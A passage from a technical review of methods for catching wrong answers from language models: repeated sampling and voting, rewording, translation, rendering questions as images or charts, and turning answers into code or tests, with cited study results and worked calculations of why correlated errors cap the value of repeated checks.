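| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
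| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (4 options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, ten results in the same direction would occur about once in a thousand times, although the ten are not fully independent because they come from only two models. Selection could also explain the difference, because a model gets fewer problems wrong with reasoning on, and those that remain may be ones that tend to produce a single wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. One pair had too few such problems. In the other nine, wrong answers again matched more often with reasoning on, by nearly the same amount.

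Voting remained more effective than these figures suggest. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the model got fewer than half its answers right, from 37% to 14% on average. The outcome of a vote on those problems depends on how the wrong answers are spread. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

With reasoning on, agreement among the eight answers was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is the more relevant measure for a check. Scored in the same way as the detectors above, agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 for the smaller model and from 0.96 to 0.94 for the larger. On the other four benchmarks together, the score fell by about 0.06 for each model. These drops are small and do not appear on every benchmark, but they suggest that the errors left after reasoning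 are somewhat harder to find by asking again. Weighting votes by signs of confidence, such as the probability of the answer or the length of the reasoning, did not help. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark that Althoubi tried significantly beat a plain vote.

### Why repeated checks reach a ceiling

The same limit applies when a program runs one checker k times and releases an answer only if it passes every time. Let α be the chance that the checker accepts a particular wrong answer and β the chance that it accepts a right one. A wrong answer passes all k checks with probability α^k. Averaging over wrong answers and applying Bayes' rule, one gets the formula that Han builds on:

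odds of correctness after k acceptances = prior odds × β^k / E[α^k]

The formula averages α^k over the wrong answers, whereas a calculation that assumed independent checks would average α first and then raise that average to the power k. If some wrong answers almost always pass, the formula's result shrinks much more slowly as k grows.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, so the prior odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. The checker accepts every right answer. It also accepts 60 of the wrong answers every time, and it accepts each of the other 140 with probability 0.1. On average it accepts 37% of wrong answers.

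| Number of checks | Wrong answers left | Share of released answers that is right | The same if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 61.4 | 92.9% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 60.1 | 93.0% | 98.7% |
| No limit | 60 | 93.0% | 100% |

The first check removes 126 wrong answers, the second about 13, and the third about one. After that, almost all the remaining wrong answers are ones the checker never catches. Testing a single check would not reveal this, because the two calculations agree at k = 1.

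Repeating a check can do harm, because real checkers also reject some right answers. If the checker in the example accepts each right answer with probability 0.9, the share of released answers that are right rises from 90.7% after one check to 91.3% after two, then falls to 82% after ten. It falls because the 60 persistent errors pass every check, while each check rejects some of the remaining right answers. Han shows that, in general, the long-run result depends on whether answers that nearly always pass are more common among the wrong answers or the right ones.

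An operator can estimate the correlation between checks from only two verdicts on each of a set of known wrong answers. The ceiling is much harder to estimate. An error that passes 95% of the time will pass eight checks in a row about two times in three, so a short series of verdicts cannot distinguish it from one that always passes.

To improve on repetition, a reworded check would have to catch some of the persistent errors. Suppose the second check in the example rewords the question, and 30 of the 60 persistent errors now pass only half the time. About 46 wrong answers remain after two checks, and 94.5% of released answers are right. This one check would do more than any number of repeats, as long as it did not also reject many right answers.

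### Writing the second version

The variance term in Eckhardt and Lee's model has a counterpart when one question can be worded in different ways. Two calls are both wrong more often when they share a randomly chosen wording than when each call's wording is chosen separately. The difference between these two rates equals the variance, across wordings, of the model's chance of answering wrongly, so rewording can reduce the rate of joint errors by at most this variance.

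Suppose half the wordings lead to an error 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Two calls with the same wording are then both wrong 41% of the time, compared with 25% if their wordings are chosen separately. If every wording led to an error 90% of the time, both calls would be wrong 81% of the time, whether or not the wordings are chosen separately. The calculation assumes that the new wordings are no harder for the model than the first. The user's own wording is often the clearest, and a worse one adds errors that the program has to treat as alarms.

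The model itself usually writes the new wording. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) had a separate instance of the same model rewrite multiple-choice questions in four ways, from swapping in synonyms to adding context. They hid the answer options from the rewriter to avoid biasing it. Rewording often lowered accuracy. On a set of difficult school science questions, Mistral-7B got 74% right with the original wording, but between 53% and 62% when it took the most common answer over ten rewordings. The researchers suggest that some rewordings may have destroyed the questions' meaning.

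One of their examples shows how this can happen without any obvious mistake. The original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the correct answer is saliva in the mouth. The expanded version refers to changes "through enzyme secretion". That is true of saliva, but two of the wrong options begin with the word "Enzymes".

A model's own paraphrase can carry over a misreading, just as its drawing can. If the model has assumed that the planks can be joined end to end, it may paraphrase the question as how many metres of plank Steve has altogether.

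Having someone else translate the questions avoids this particular problem. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared human translations of questions into 16 languages besides English with versions from Google Translate. The models did about equally well with both, so translation quality probably didn't limit their performance.

A separate author is not always an improvement, though, since a weaker model may bring different errors but also poorer ideas. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, varied prompts by inserting short ideas about how to approach the question. They gave GPT-4o-mini 100 attempts at each question in MMLU-Pro. It got 78.5% of the questions right at least once with an unchanged prompt, 83.5% when it wrote the ideas itself, 80.0% when the older GPT-3.5-turbo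 wrote them, and 87.0% when they came from a pool of four models.

The program then has to decide whether two answers are the same. This is easy for option letters, and numbers usually need only a standard format. Free-text answers have to be compared by meaning, sometimes across languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) includes a prompt that lists answers in several languages and tells the model to find the correct one by majority vote, so a language model also does the comparison. If it is too lenient, it will miss disagreements that should have been flagged, and if it is too strict, it will mistake differences in phrasing for errors.

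### Rewording against plain repetition

A fair test has to let both methods generate the same amount of text. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tests seven methods meant to improve a model's reasoning, several of which have the model criticise and revise its own work. All seven make the model write more, sometimes five or ten times as much. When repeated sampling with a vote was allowed the same amount of text, none of the seven beat it in any of four settings, and it did significantly better in six comparisons. The models were small, and small models are poor judges of their own work, so these methods might work better with stronger models.

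Gao and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of wording and language. They tested three models with about 70 billion parameters each on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, and drew four answers per question. To get them, they repeated the English question, used paraphrases written by a language model, or used translations into different languages. In the table, "vote" is the share of questions on which the majority answer was right, and "any right" is the share on which at least one of the four answers was right. The translation results use the human translations and are averaged over all sets of four languages.

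| Model | Measure | Repeated | Paraphrased | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Vote | 53.6% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| | Any right | 65.9% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Vote | 49.8% | 51.6% | 48.8% |
| | Any right | 66.4% | 68.7% | 70.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Vote | 62.9% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| | Any right | 74.3% | 71.1% | 75.5% |

Translation did slightly worse than repetition in the vote for all three models, while paraphrase helped one model and hurt two. However, translation more often produced at least one right answer, and its lead grew to around 8 percentage points with 17 answers per question. Gao and colleagues conclude that using several languages has a higher potential, which a better method of choosing among the answers could realise. Having the model judge between pairs of its own answers did not realise it either.

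Guessing can inflate the "any right" figures because each question has only four options. Four random guesses would include the right option on 68% of questions, and 17 guesses would on 99%. A method can therefore raise its figure just by giving more varied answers. Some of the gain from translation may come from this, since the models were probably less confident in languages such as Swahili and Telugu.

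Other changes to the prompt produce the same split. Wang and colleagues found that inserting ideas into the prompt increased the share of problems with at least one right answer in mathematics, in coding and on MMLU-Pro. But when they took the majority answer on a mathematics benchmark, the varied prompts brought no consistent gain over repeating the same prompt. They also compared five kinds of insertion, ranging from irrelevant text to an exact copy of the question. Ideas relevant to the question helped most, rephrasings helped less, and the exact copy did not help at all.

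Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested varied instructions on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with the open model gpt-oss-120b making eight attempts at each. In 21 runs with identical instructions, a vote among the eight attempts solved 39.3 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Three mixtures of strategies, such as starting from small cases or working backwards, solved 40, 40 and 38. Each mixture was run only once, and all three results are within the normal variation, so they don't establish Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity makes performance worse, though they do make a large benefit unlikely. At a lower temperature, where repeated answers vary less and mixing should help more, a mixture solved 36 problems and identical instructions solved 38.

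Another way to vary the prompt is to give the model different roles. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three copies of a model played a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, and judged whether evidence supported a claim. Across six datasets, the advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.86 with the expert's. Their correlation with the sceptic's errors was 0.52 overall, ranging from 0.29 on one dataset to 0.98 on another. Telling a model to doubt the claim can therefore change which cases it gets wrong, but switching it from advocate to expert makes little difference. The copies answered in turn, so some of the correlation may come from later copies following earlier ones.

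Wording can still affect answers. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines experiments that change one detail of a prompt to see whether the model's output depends on it. In 14 cases, the effect was distinguishable from the variation among repeated answers. In 12 of those, it was no longer distinguishable when the comparison was with paraphrases of the prompt. The two tests use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop, but the result suggests that harmless rewording can shift answers about as much as many deliberate changes do. A checker that compares wordings would count those shifts as disagreement.

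A check has to disagree with wrong answers much more often than with right ones, and votes measure this only indirectly. Yang and colleagues measured it more directly by scoring how well agreement among answers separated right from wrong. On the difficult science questions, Mistral-7B scored about 0.60 with ordinary sampling and between 0.82 and 0.86 with rewordings added. For Llama-2-13B, rewording lowered the score on all three sets of questions. Mistral's gain is partly misleading because its final answers also became less accurate, so the rewording must have caused some of the errors that the method detected so well.

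Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, kept the question the same but made the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Across four phrases and two sets of factual questions, 83–90% of right answers stayed the same, compared with 33–48% of wrong ones.

With "It must be", 57% of the answers that survived were right, up from 34.5% of all the model's answers on that set, but 43% of the survivors were still wrong. The model, a version of GPT-3, is long out of date. The researchers also compared answers at temperature zero, where repeating the same prompt would have changed nothing, so their figures don't show whether the phrases would have beaten repeated sampling at a higher temperature.

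### Confident errors that depend on the wording

Rewording is most likely to help when a model answers one version of a question correctly and gives a confident wrong answer to another. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected factual questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put them in two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other contains small deliberate mistakes and describes two students taking a test that they only need to pass.

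The models now got some of these questions wrong. In between 10% and 40% of the errors, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Repeating the question in the same setting would expose few of the most certain errors, since the model would usually give the same answer again. Asking the bare question would expose all of them, but only because the researchers had selected questions that the models could answer in that form.

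Changing the wording was not enough by itself, because many of the confident errors from one setting recurred in the other. When Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first word, 21–35% of all the confident errors that Llama and Mistral made in either setting appeared in both, compared with 4–13% for randomly chosen errors. If the two settings produced equal numbers of confident errors, between a third and a half of those in one recurred in the other. The overlap was smaller with other measures of certainty, but still greater than chance. A program that swapped one distracting setting for another would therefore miss many errors that the plain question would catch.

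GPT-4.1 shows signs of the same dependence. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed a public dataset of its answers, collected by 53 people who each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question in each run. A fixed favourite answer for each question accounted for 81–93% of the agreement on wrong answers in the multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% in competition mathematics. The rest is consistent with a favourite that changes from run to run.

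For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, the most common answer differed between two runs on 40% of the science questions and 82% of the mathematics problems. Even when at least 84% of the answers in a mathematics run agreed, the most common answer in the other run was different 78% of the time. Anyone who had tried only one prompt would have found such strong agreement convincing. The collection does not record settings such as temperature, and the contributors' prompts and software varied together, so wording may be only part of the cause. The new answer was not necessarily right either, because single answers from these models on mathematics were right only 12–38% of the time.

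Rewording a question may not expose a false belief. If a model has learned the wrong date for an event, it may give that date whether the question is worded as a child would ask it, worded formally or translated into French. This agreement looks like stronger evidence than agreement between repeats of the same wording, but the answer is still wrong. Simhi and colleagues excluded such cases by starting from questions the models could answer. Tan and colleagues included them but asked each question in only one wording, so the self-consistent errors they found include both false beliefs and errors that a better wording would have removed. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to reword the questions behind those errors many times and count the errors that never change. The experimenter would also have to reword questions the model answered correctly, to see how many of those answers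 become wrong.

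## Presenting the same information as text or as an image

A model processes a reworded question the same way as the original, but it processes an image differently, at least at first. Multimodal models, which accept both text and images, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. A separate component, the visual encoder, converts an image into a sequence of visual tokens. Both kinds of token then enter the same language model, which writes the answer. The six open models that Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested in *Reading, Not Thinking* all have this design.

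The same content can therefore lead to different answers when it is presented as text and as an image. The encoder may misread a character or a bar, and the language model may process visual tokens differently from text tokens, for instance by reasoning less before it answers. Researchers use "modality gap" to mean both the difference in accuracy between the two forms and the separation between text and image representations inside the model.

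The effect of presenting a problem as an image depends on what the image shows. A picture of the printed planks problem contains the same words and can be misread in the same ways, while a drawing of the planks depends on how the person who drew it understood the problem. The experiments below mostly avoid this difficulty by using images of printed text, or charts that a program draws from known data.

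### Agreement across text, image and mixed forms

In *Same Content, Different Answers*, Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 15 multimodal models the same questions as plain text, as a picture of that text, and with part of the question as text and part as a picture. Their benchmark, REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), draws on general-knowledge questions (MMLU), school science questions (ARC), arithmetic word problems (GSM-Symbolic) and newly written systems of equations. For all three versions, the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning.

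To rule out reading errors, the researchers also had each model transcribe every picture. The main results count only the questions on which the model copied every letter and digit correctly. The share of these questions that got the same answer in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 90.3%. No model's score fell by more than 1.6 percentage points when the questions with transcription errors were included, so misread characters explain little of the disagreement. Low scores partly reflect low ability, since a model that can barely solve a problem in any form will give inconsistent answers.

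Agreement alone does not show whether the extra forms would work as a check, but the published figures allow a rough calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose a program accepts a model's text answer only if the image and mixed forms give the same answer. GPT-5-mini solved 93.4% of the MMLU questions in at least one form. It failed 13.3% of those in at least one other form, so it was right in all three on 81.0% of all questions. Its three answers agreed on 85.8% of questions, so they agreed on a wrong answer for 4.8%. The model got 10.7% of questions wrong in text, so about 45% of its wrong text answers would be accepted.

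| Model and questions | Text answers that were wrong | Right text answers passed | Wrong text answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, MMLU | 10.7% | 91% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 15.6% | 80% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, GSM-Symbolic | 4.9% | 95% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM-Symbolic | 8.6% | 88% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini, equations | 34.7% | 59% | 2% |

Almost half of the wrong MMLU answers stayed the same through two changes of form. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, and with only four options, wrong answers can easily match. MMLU also tests knowledge, and a model that has learned something false should give the same wrong answer whether the question is shown as text or as an image. The equations have open answers and need no outside knowledge, and almost none of the wrong answers to them stayed the same. However, the check would also have rejected 41% of the right answers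 to the equations.

### A test of independence on equations

The systems of equations are the cleanest part of REST because the puzzles were new, so no model could have memorised them, and nearly all the models transcribed them perfectly. Each of the 150 puzzles gives three to five equations, such as 2A + B = 15, and asks for the value of another expression. Every letter stands for a whole number from 1 to 9.

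If the three forms failed independently, the share of puzzles solved in all three would equal the product of the three accuracies. For GPT-5-mini, accuracies of 98.7% in text, 95.3% in mixed form and 97.3% as an image multiply to 91.5%, close to the observed agreement of 91.9%. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracies of 65.3%, 61.3% and 62.0% multiply to 24.8%, but the observed agreement was 39.3%. Like the table above, these products are calculated from the published figures; van Sprang and colleagues did not test for independence.

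GPT-5-mini's errors look independent across the three forms, unlike GPT-4o-mini's, but there are too few of them to distinguish independence from a moderate correlation. GPT-5-mini made only 13 errors in total on the 149 puzzles that count, and it solved 137 of those puzzles in all three forms. It would have solved 136 if no two errors had fallen on the same puzzle, and 142 if the errors had overlapped as much as possible.

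GPT-4o-mini made enough errors to show that it tended to fail the same puzzles in different forms. It solved 58 puzzles in all three forms and failed 25 in all three. If errors in the three forms were independent, the expected counts would be about 37 and 8. Differences in difficulty could explain much of this, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, because a puzzle with five unknowns is harder than one with three in any form.

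Agreement also counts cases where all three forms give the same wrong answer, so it can overstate how often they are all correct. Here, only one of the 59 agreements was on a wrong answer. On the other 24 puzzles that GPT-4o-mini failed in every form, its answers differed, so a program comparing them would have flagged the disagreement. Asking three times in text might have worked just as well. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero and did not compare the three forms with repeated samples of one form, so REST can't show what changing the form added.

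A larger data set also points to some dependence. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 21,782 questions about everyday culture, such as which region a food belongs to. The text version names the food and the image version shows it. GPT-4o answered 63.4% of the questions correctly in text and 92.0% with images. It answered 60.8% correctly in both forms, compared with the 58.3% that independence predicts (φ = 0.19). With images, it was wrong on 15% of the questions it had missed in text and 4% of those it had got right. The images would therefore have corrected most of the text errors, but probably because they added information. An image model drew each picture from a prompt that included the answer and the region, so the picture can contain clues that the text lacks.

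### Eight redrawings against eight samples

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, August 2026) includes the comparison with repeated sampling that REST lacks. Its program, RENDEQ, draws charts from known data and then re-renders them, which means redrawing them with a different plotting library, palette, font or layout. The data stay the same, so the right answer can't change, and any change in the answer comes from the model.

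Three open models each answered 1,050 questions covering seven kinds of chart. In one condition, the model answered each question once for each of eight drawings, at temperature zero. In the other, it answered eight times from a single drawing at temperature 0.7, as in self-consistency. The final answer was the most common one, or the median if the answers were numbers.

| Model | One answer | Vote over eight samples | Vote over eight redrawings | Gain in AUROC over sampling |
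|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.1% | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1% | 56.3% | 62.6% | 0.061 |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3% | 57.6% | 62.4% | 0.157 |

Redrawing beat sampling by 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points of accuracy. The last column, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), matters more for a check. As in the earlier table of error detectors, it is the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one. Here the ranking is by agreement among the eight answers, and redrawing raised the AUROC by about 0.10 across the three models.

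This is better evidence for changing the form than most of the paraphrase experiments gave, because it measures how well agreement separates right from wrong answers and allows both methods eight calls. But the two conditions also used different temperatures, so the drawing was not the only difference between them. Khanbayov and Kurban also did not test whether ordinary image changes, such as blurring or cropping, would work as well. The models are small and date from 2024 and early 2025.

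The models struggled mostly with reading the charts. When asked separately for the values needed to answer each question, they misread at least one value on 80% of questions. On only 5.6% of questions, they read every value correctly but still answered incorrectly. Misreading the data is an error of meaning, so redrawing the chart can expose misreadings that depend on how it looks.

The plotting library had the largest effect. Two drawings from different libraries, Matplotlib and Plotly, produced different answers 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.5% for two drawings from the same library. Labels on the bars had the next largest effect, at 4.3 percentage points, followed by the direction of the bars, at 1.9. Eleven other features, including tick density, had effects too small to distinguish from zero. Switching library changes many details at once, so it is unclear from this result which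 of them changed the models' answers.

A software fault provided an accidental test of this. In an earlier run, a space in a folder name stopped Plotly from working, and the program drew every chart in Matplotlib without warning. The colours, fonts and layouts still varied, but agreement across redrawings predicted correctness less well than agreement across samples, with an AUROC 0.054 lower. After the researchers fixed the fault, the AUROC for redrawings was 0.102 higher than for samples. Varying the charts' appearance improved the check only when it included a change that affected how the models read the charts.

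### When agreement guarantees a right answer

Even with the fault fixed, 8% to 14% of the answers in the highest band of agreement were wrong, depending on the model. Khanbayov and Kurban derive a condition under which this can't happen.

For a given question, let p be the probability that the model answers correctly on a randomly chosen drawing, and let β be the probability of its most common wrong answer. Suppose the wrong answers spread over at least L alternatives, in the sense that the most common one accounts for no more than 1/L of them:

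β ≤ (1 − p)/L

If the majority answer is wrong, its share of all answers is β. Since p cannot be negative, that share is at most 1/L. So a majority answer with a share above 1/L must be right.

For example, suppose the right answer is 40, and a model answers 40 on 30% of drawings, 50 on 35% and 60 on the other 35%. The wrong answers split evenly, so L is 2. Each wrong answer is more common than the right one, but neither can exceed half of the total. If every misreading produced 50 instead, L would be 1, the threshold would be 100%, and no level of agreement could guarantee a right answer.

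The proof doesn't depend on images, so the same threshold applies to repeated samples, paraphrases and translations. A change of form improves the check if it makes wrong answers match less often, which raises L. Reasoning may do the opposite, since Althoubi found that it makes wrong answers match more often.

Measuring L requires knowing the right answers, so Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring it on generated charts and then using the resulting threshold on other charts. On multiple-choice and other non-numerical questions where the majority was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold between 67% and 75%. But a threshold based on the median guarantees nothing about an individual answer, because about half of these questions have a lower L. On 27–31% of them, L was exactly 1, meaning the model gave only one distinct wrong answer.

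Using eight drawings also overestimates agreement. If four answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the leading answer's share among eight draws averages 0.54, because a different answer sometimes comes out ahead by chance. The threshold is therefore more useful in practice for explaining why agreement fails than for certifying answers.

### Misreadings that survive every drawing

An error with L = 1 can survive any number of redrawings. In *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026), Khanbayov and Kurban look for such errors by changing the data as well as the drawing. Suppose a model reads every value on a chart 10 too high. It reads a bar of 40 as 50 in every style, so redrawing the chart doesn't reveal the error. If the program doubles the data, the bar becomes 80 and the model reads 90. This reveals the error, because doubling its first answer would give 100.

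A model that reads everything 25% too high reads a bar of 40 as 50. Doubling the data doesn't expose the error, because the model reads the new bar as 100, exactly as expected. It would fail a test that adds 10 to the data, since it would read the new bar of 50 as 62.5 instead of the expected 60. Together, the two changes catch every misreading of the form ax + b, where x is the true value. Multiplying the data by c creates a mismatch of b(1 − c) between the actual and expected readings, which is zero only if b = 0. Adding d creates a mismatch of d(a − 1), which is zero only if a = 1. A model that passes both tests therefore reads the value correctly, assuming that a and b stay the same when the data changes.

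On 900 chart questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 97 wrong answers despite at least 75% agreement among its answers across redrawings of the chart. Changing the data flagged 53.6% of these errors, but also 14% of the model's right answers. At the same false-alarm rate, repeated sampling flagged 23.1%, though the researchers measured this on only a third of the questions. Changing the data worked poorly when the model confused labels. A model that always mistakes A for B and B for A will still do so after the program swaps them. Swapping labels flagged only 2 of the 31 errors on which the researchers tried it.

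This method needs the data behind the chart, and a program that has the data can often compute the answer itself. If the chart is available only as an image, another model has to extract the data first, which adds another source of error.

### Why an image can be a worse check

Models often reason less about an image than about the same words as text. In tests by Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters per response to text and 32 per response to an image. Pixtral-12B's average fell from 115 to 23. Without intermediate steps, a model has less chance to notice a mistake. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of the errors on images and 11.1% of those on text, while the shares due to missing knowledge and faulty reasoning hardly changed. These are shares of a sample of errors, so they don't show how much more often each kind occurred.

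The loss of accuracy can make a check useless. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-VL-8B got 93.6% right in text and 30.7% right from images. A program that flagged every problem where the two answers differed would flag a right text answer on at least 62.9% of the problems. Only 6.4% of the text answers were wrong, so at least nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The model does fail on different problems when it reads images, but most of those failures don't help find errors in its text answers.

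The gap varies widely between models and tasks. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the study, answered 95.8% of GSM8K questions correctly from text and 96.5% from images. On questions about scientific papers, all five models tested did better with images of the pages than with the text, perhaps because their training included many such documents. But on questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.2 scored 97.5% with text and only 71.7% with screenshots.

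The appearance of the text also matters. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of font could change accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and that a handwriting font lowered it the most. Van Sprang and colleagues found little difference among three fonts, all closer to ordinary print than the handwriting font, but most of their models did better with red or yellow text than with black. They also asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions. GPT-5-mini got 96.4% right from a text description, 94.0% from a diagram and 61.5% from a photograph of the board. A diagram could plausibly serve as a second form here, but the photograph would mostly add errors.

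One way to recover the accuracy lost on images is to have the model transcribe the image, then send it the transcript as a new text question. This raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 42.5% to 87.9%. But the model then solves the problem from text again, so only the transcription step differs from the original attempt. Asking the model to reason step by step about the image keeps the input different and may avoid some of the loss, as the small gaps for GPT-5-mini on REST suggest.

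### Training on the majority answer

If agreement across forms is a sign of correctness, a developer might use the majority answer as a training label instead of finding the correct answer. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026) trained models on the majority answer across altered inputs and reported gains on nine benchmarks, according to Khanbayov and Kurban.

Khanbayov and Kurban tried a similar method on charts. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer 250 questions about five kinds of chart, with eight drawings of each, and trained it on its own majority answers. They then tested it on 100 questions about pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes, which they had left out of the training. Accuracy on these charts fell in all five runs, by 8.4 to 18.8 percentage points for single drawings and by 10.4 to 27.2 points for a vote over eight, although the model's answers agreed with each other more often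 each time.

In every run, agreement also came to predict correctness less well on the kinds of chart used in training. The scatter plots show how this can happen. Before training, the model got only 20–32% of the scatter-plot questions right, so many of its majority labels were wrong. After training, its accuracy on these questions was about the same in three runs and had fallen to between 0% and 6% in the other two. Training on a wrong majority can teach the model to give the same wrong answer more often, which raises agreement and lowers L.

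The two results do not directly contradict each other. Kaya and colleagues used natural images and different models, and combined the answers token by token, while Khanbayov and Kurban compared finished answers. The chart experiment used one model and one training set-up. Some of the fall may come from training on so few charts, regardless of the labels. Training the model on the correct answers to the same 250 questions would show how much of the fall the majority labels caused.

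Sun and colleagues had more success with a different kind of self-training. They collected Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning on text versions of GSM8K problems, kept the cases where it reached the right answer, and trained the model to produce the same reasoning from images. Its accuracy on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%. In a variant of the experiment, keeping the wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. The model was right on about 94% of the text problems, so, unlike in the chart experiment, few of its labels were wrong.

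However, this training may make the model a less independent checker. It teaches the model to reason about an image as it would about text, so its answers from images may become more accurate but also more likely to repeat its mistakes from text. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy in each form but not how often the errors coincided.

### Shared and separate processing inside the model

Van Sprang and colleagues presented each of 1,000 objects as a photograph, a picture of its written name and the name as text. For the open models, they averaged the internal activations for each input and checked whether the image's closest match among the text inputs was the right name. Models that matched the forms more accurately also tended to give more consistent answers on REST. This is only a correlation, and more capable models may do better on both measures.

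In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (November 2026), Cho and Park studied how three models that accept sound, images and text choose their answers. They compared the models' answers to four-option questions based on matching audio and images. At each layer of the shared language model, they looked for the directions in the activations that best predicted which option the model would choose. In the final layer, three directions were enough to recover the choice 94–100% of the time, whether the input was sound or an image.

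The activations lay close together along these directions when the answers to the two forms agreed, and were typically 1.9 to 5.3 times further apart when the answers differed. For questions on which the answers agreed, Cho and Park then shifted the activations for one form towards another option, which made the answers disagree in 77–100% of cases. Applying the same shift to both forms caused disagreement in only 5–25%, because both answers usually changed together. Similar shifts in earlier layers, before the answer could be decoded, changed almost nothing.

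These results suggest that the language model uses a common internal code for its answer, regardless of which encoder processed the input. This fits the idea that changing the input's form can expose an encoder's mistakes but tends to preserve factual errors in the shared language model. However, the experiments compared sound with images, not text with images, and did not separate correct agreements from incorrect ones. Finding where shared errors begin would require tracing cases in which both forms lead to the same wrong answer, and testing whether correcting the activations in one form also corrects the other.

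## Turning an answer into code, tests or a formal statement

A model that rewords, translates or draws a problem still has to solve the new version itself. With code, tests and formal statements, an ordinary program does part of the work. The model first translates the problem or its answer into a formal language. Then an interpreter runs the code, a test runner compares outputs with expected values, or a proof checker examines a proof.

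Running the code is independent of the model, since an interpreter divides two numbers the same way whichever model wrote the line. But writing the code relies on the model's reading of the problem, which may be the same reading that produced the wrong answer.

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem about a shirt that sells for 14.40 dollars at 60% off. The buyer pays 40% of the original price, so that price was 36 dollars. If a model misreads "60% off" as "60% of" and answers 24, code based on the same misreading confirms the wrong answer, as in the planks problem. The table shows this case and four others.

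| What the model did | Answer | Code for the check | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and calculated correctly | 36 | 14.40 / 0.4 | 36 | Right answer passes |
| Read correctly but slipped in the division | 34 | 14.40 / 0.4 | 36 | Error caught |
| Misread the problem both times | 24 | 14.40 / 0.6 | 24 | Error passes |
| Misread the problem only when answering | 24 | 14.40 / 0.4 | 36 | Error caught |
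| Misread the problem only when writing the code | 36 | 14.40 / 0.6 | 24 | False alarm |

The number of wrong answers that pass depends on how often the model repeats its misreadings. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, 60 through slips and 40 through misreadings, and repeats 80% of the misreadings when it writes the code. The check catches all 60 slips and 8 of the misreadings, so 32 wrong answers pass. A better model that makes only 10 slips but the same 40 misreadings gives half as many wrong answers. The check still passes 32 of them, so the false acceptance rate doubles from 32% to 64%.

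### Tests written after the code

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with an expected value. Running the test is mechanical, but whoever writes it has to supply the expected value. If a model takes that value from its own faulty program, the program will pass the test.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this weakens the tests. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write ten programs for each task in three sets of Python problems. They kept only programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, and discarded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. For each task they chose the program that failed the fewest of these tests, so most of the remaining faults were hard to find.

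The models wrote tests under two conditions. In one, the conversation contained the task and the faulty program, which appeared as the model's own earlier answer. In the other, the model saw only the task description, in a new conversation. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct program. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written in a new conversation detected 25%. The detection rate was higher in the new conversation for all five models, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

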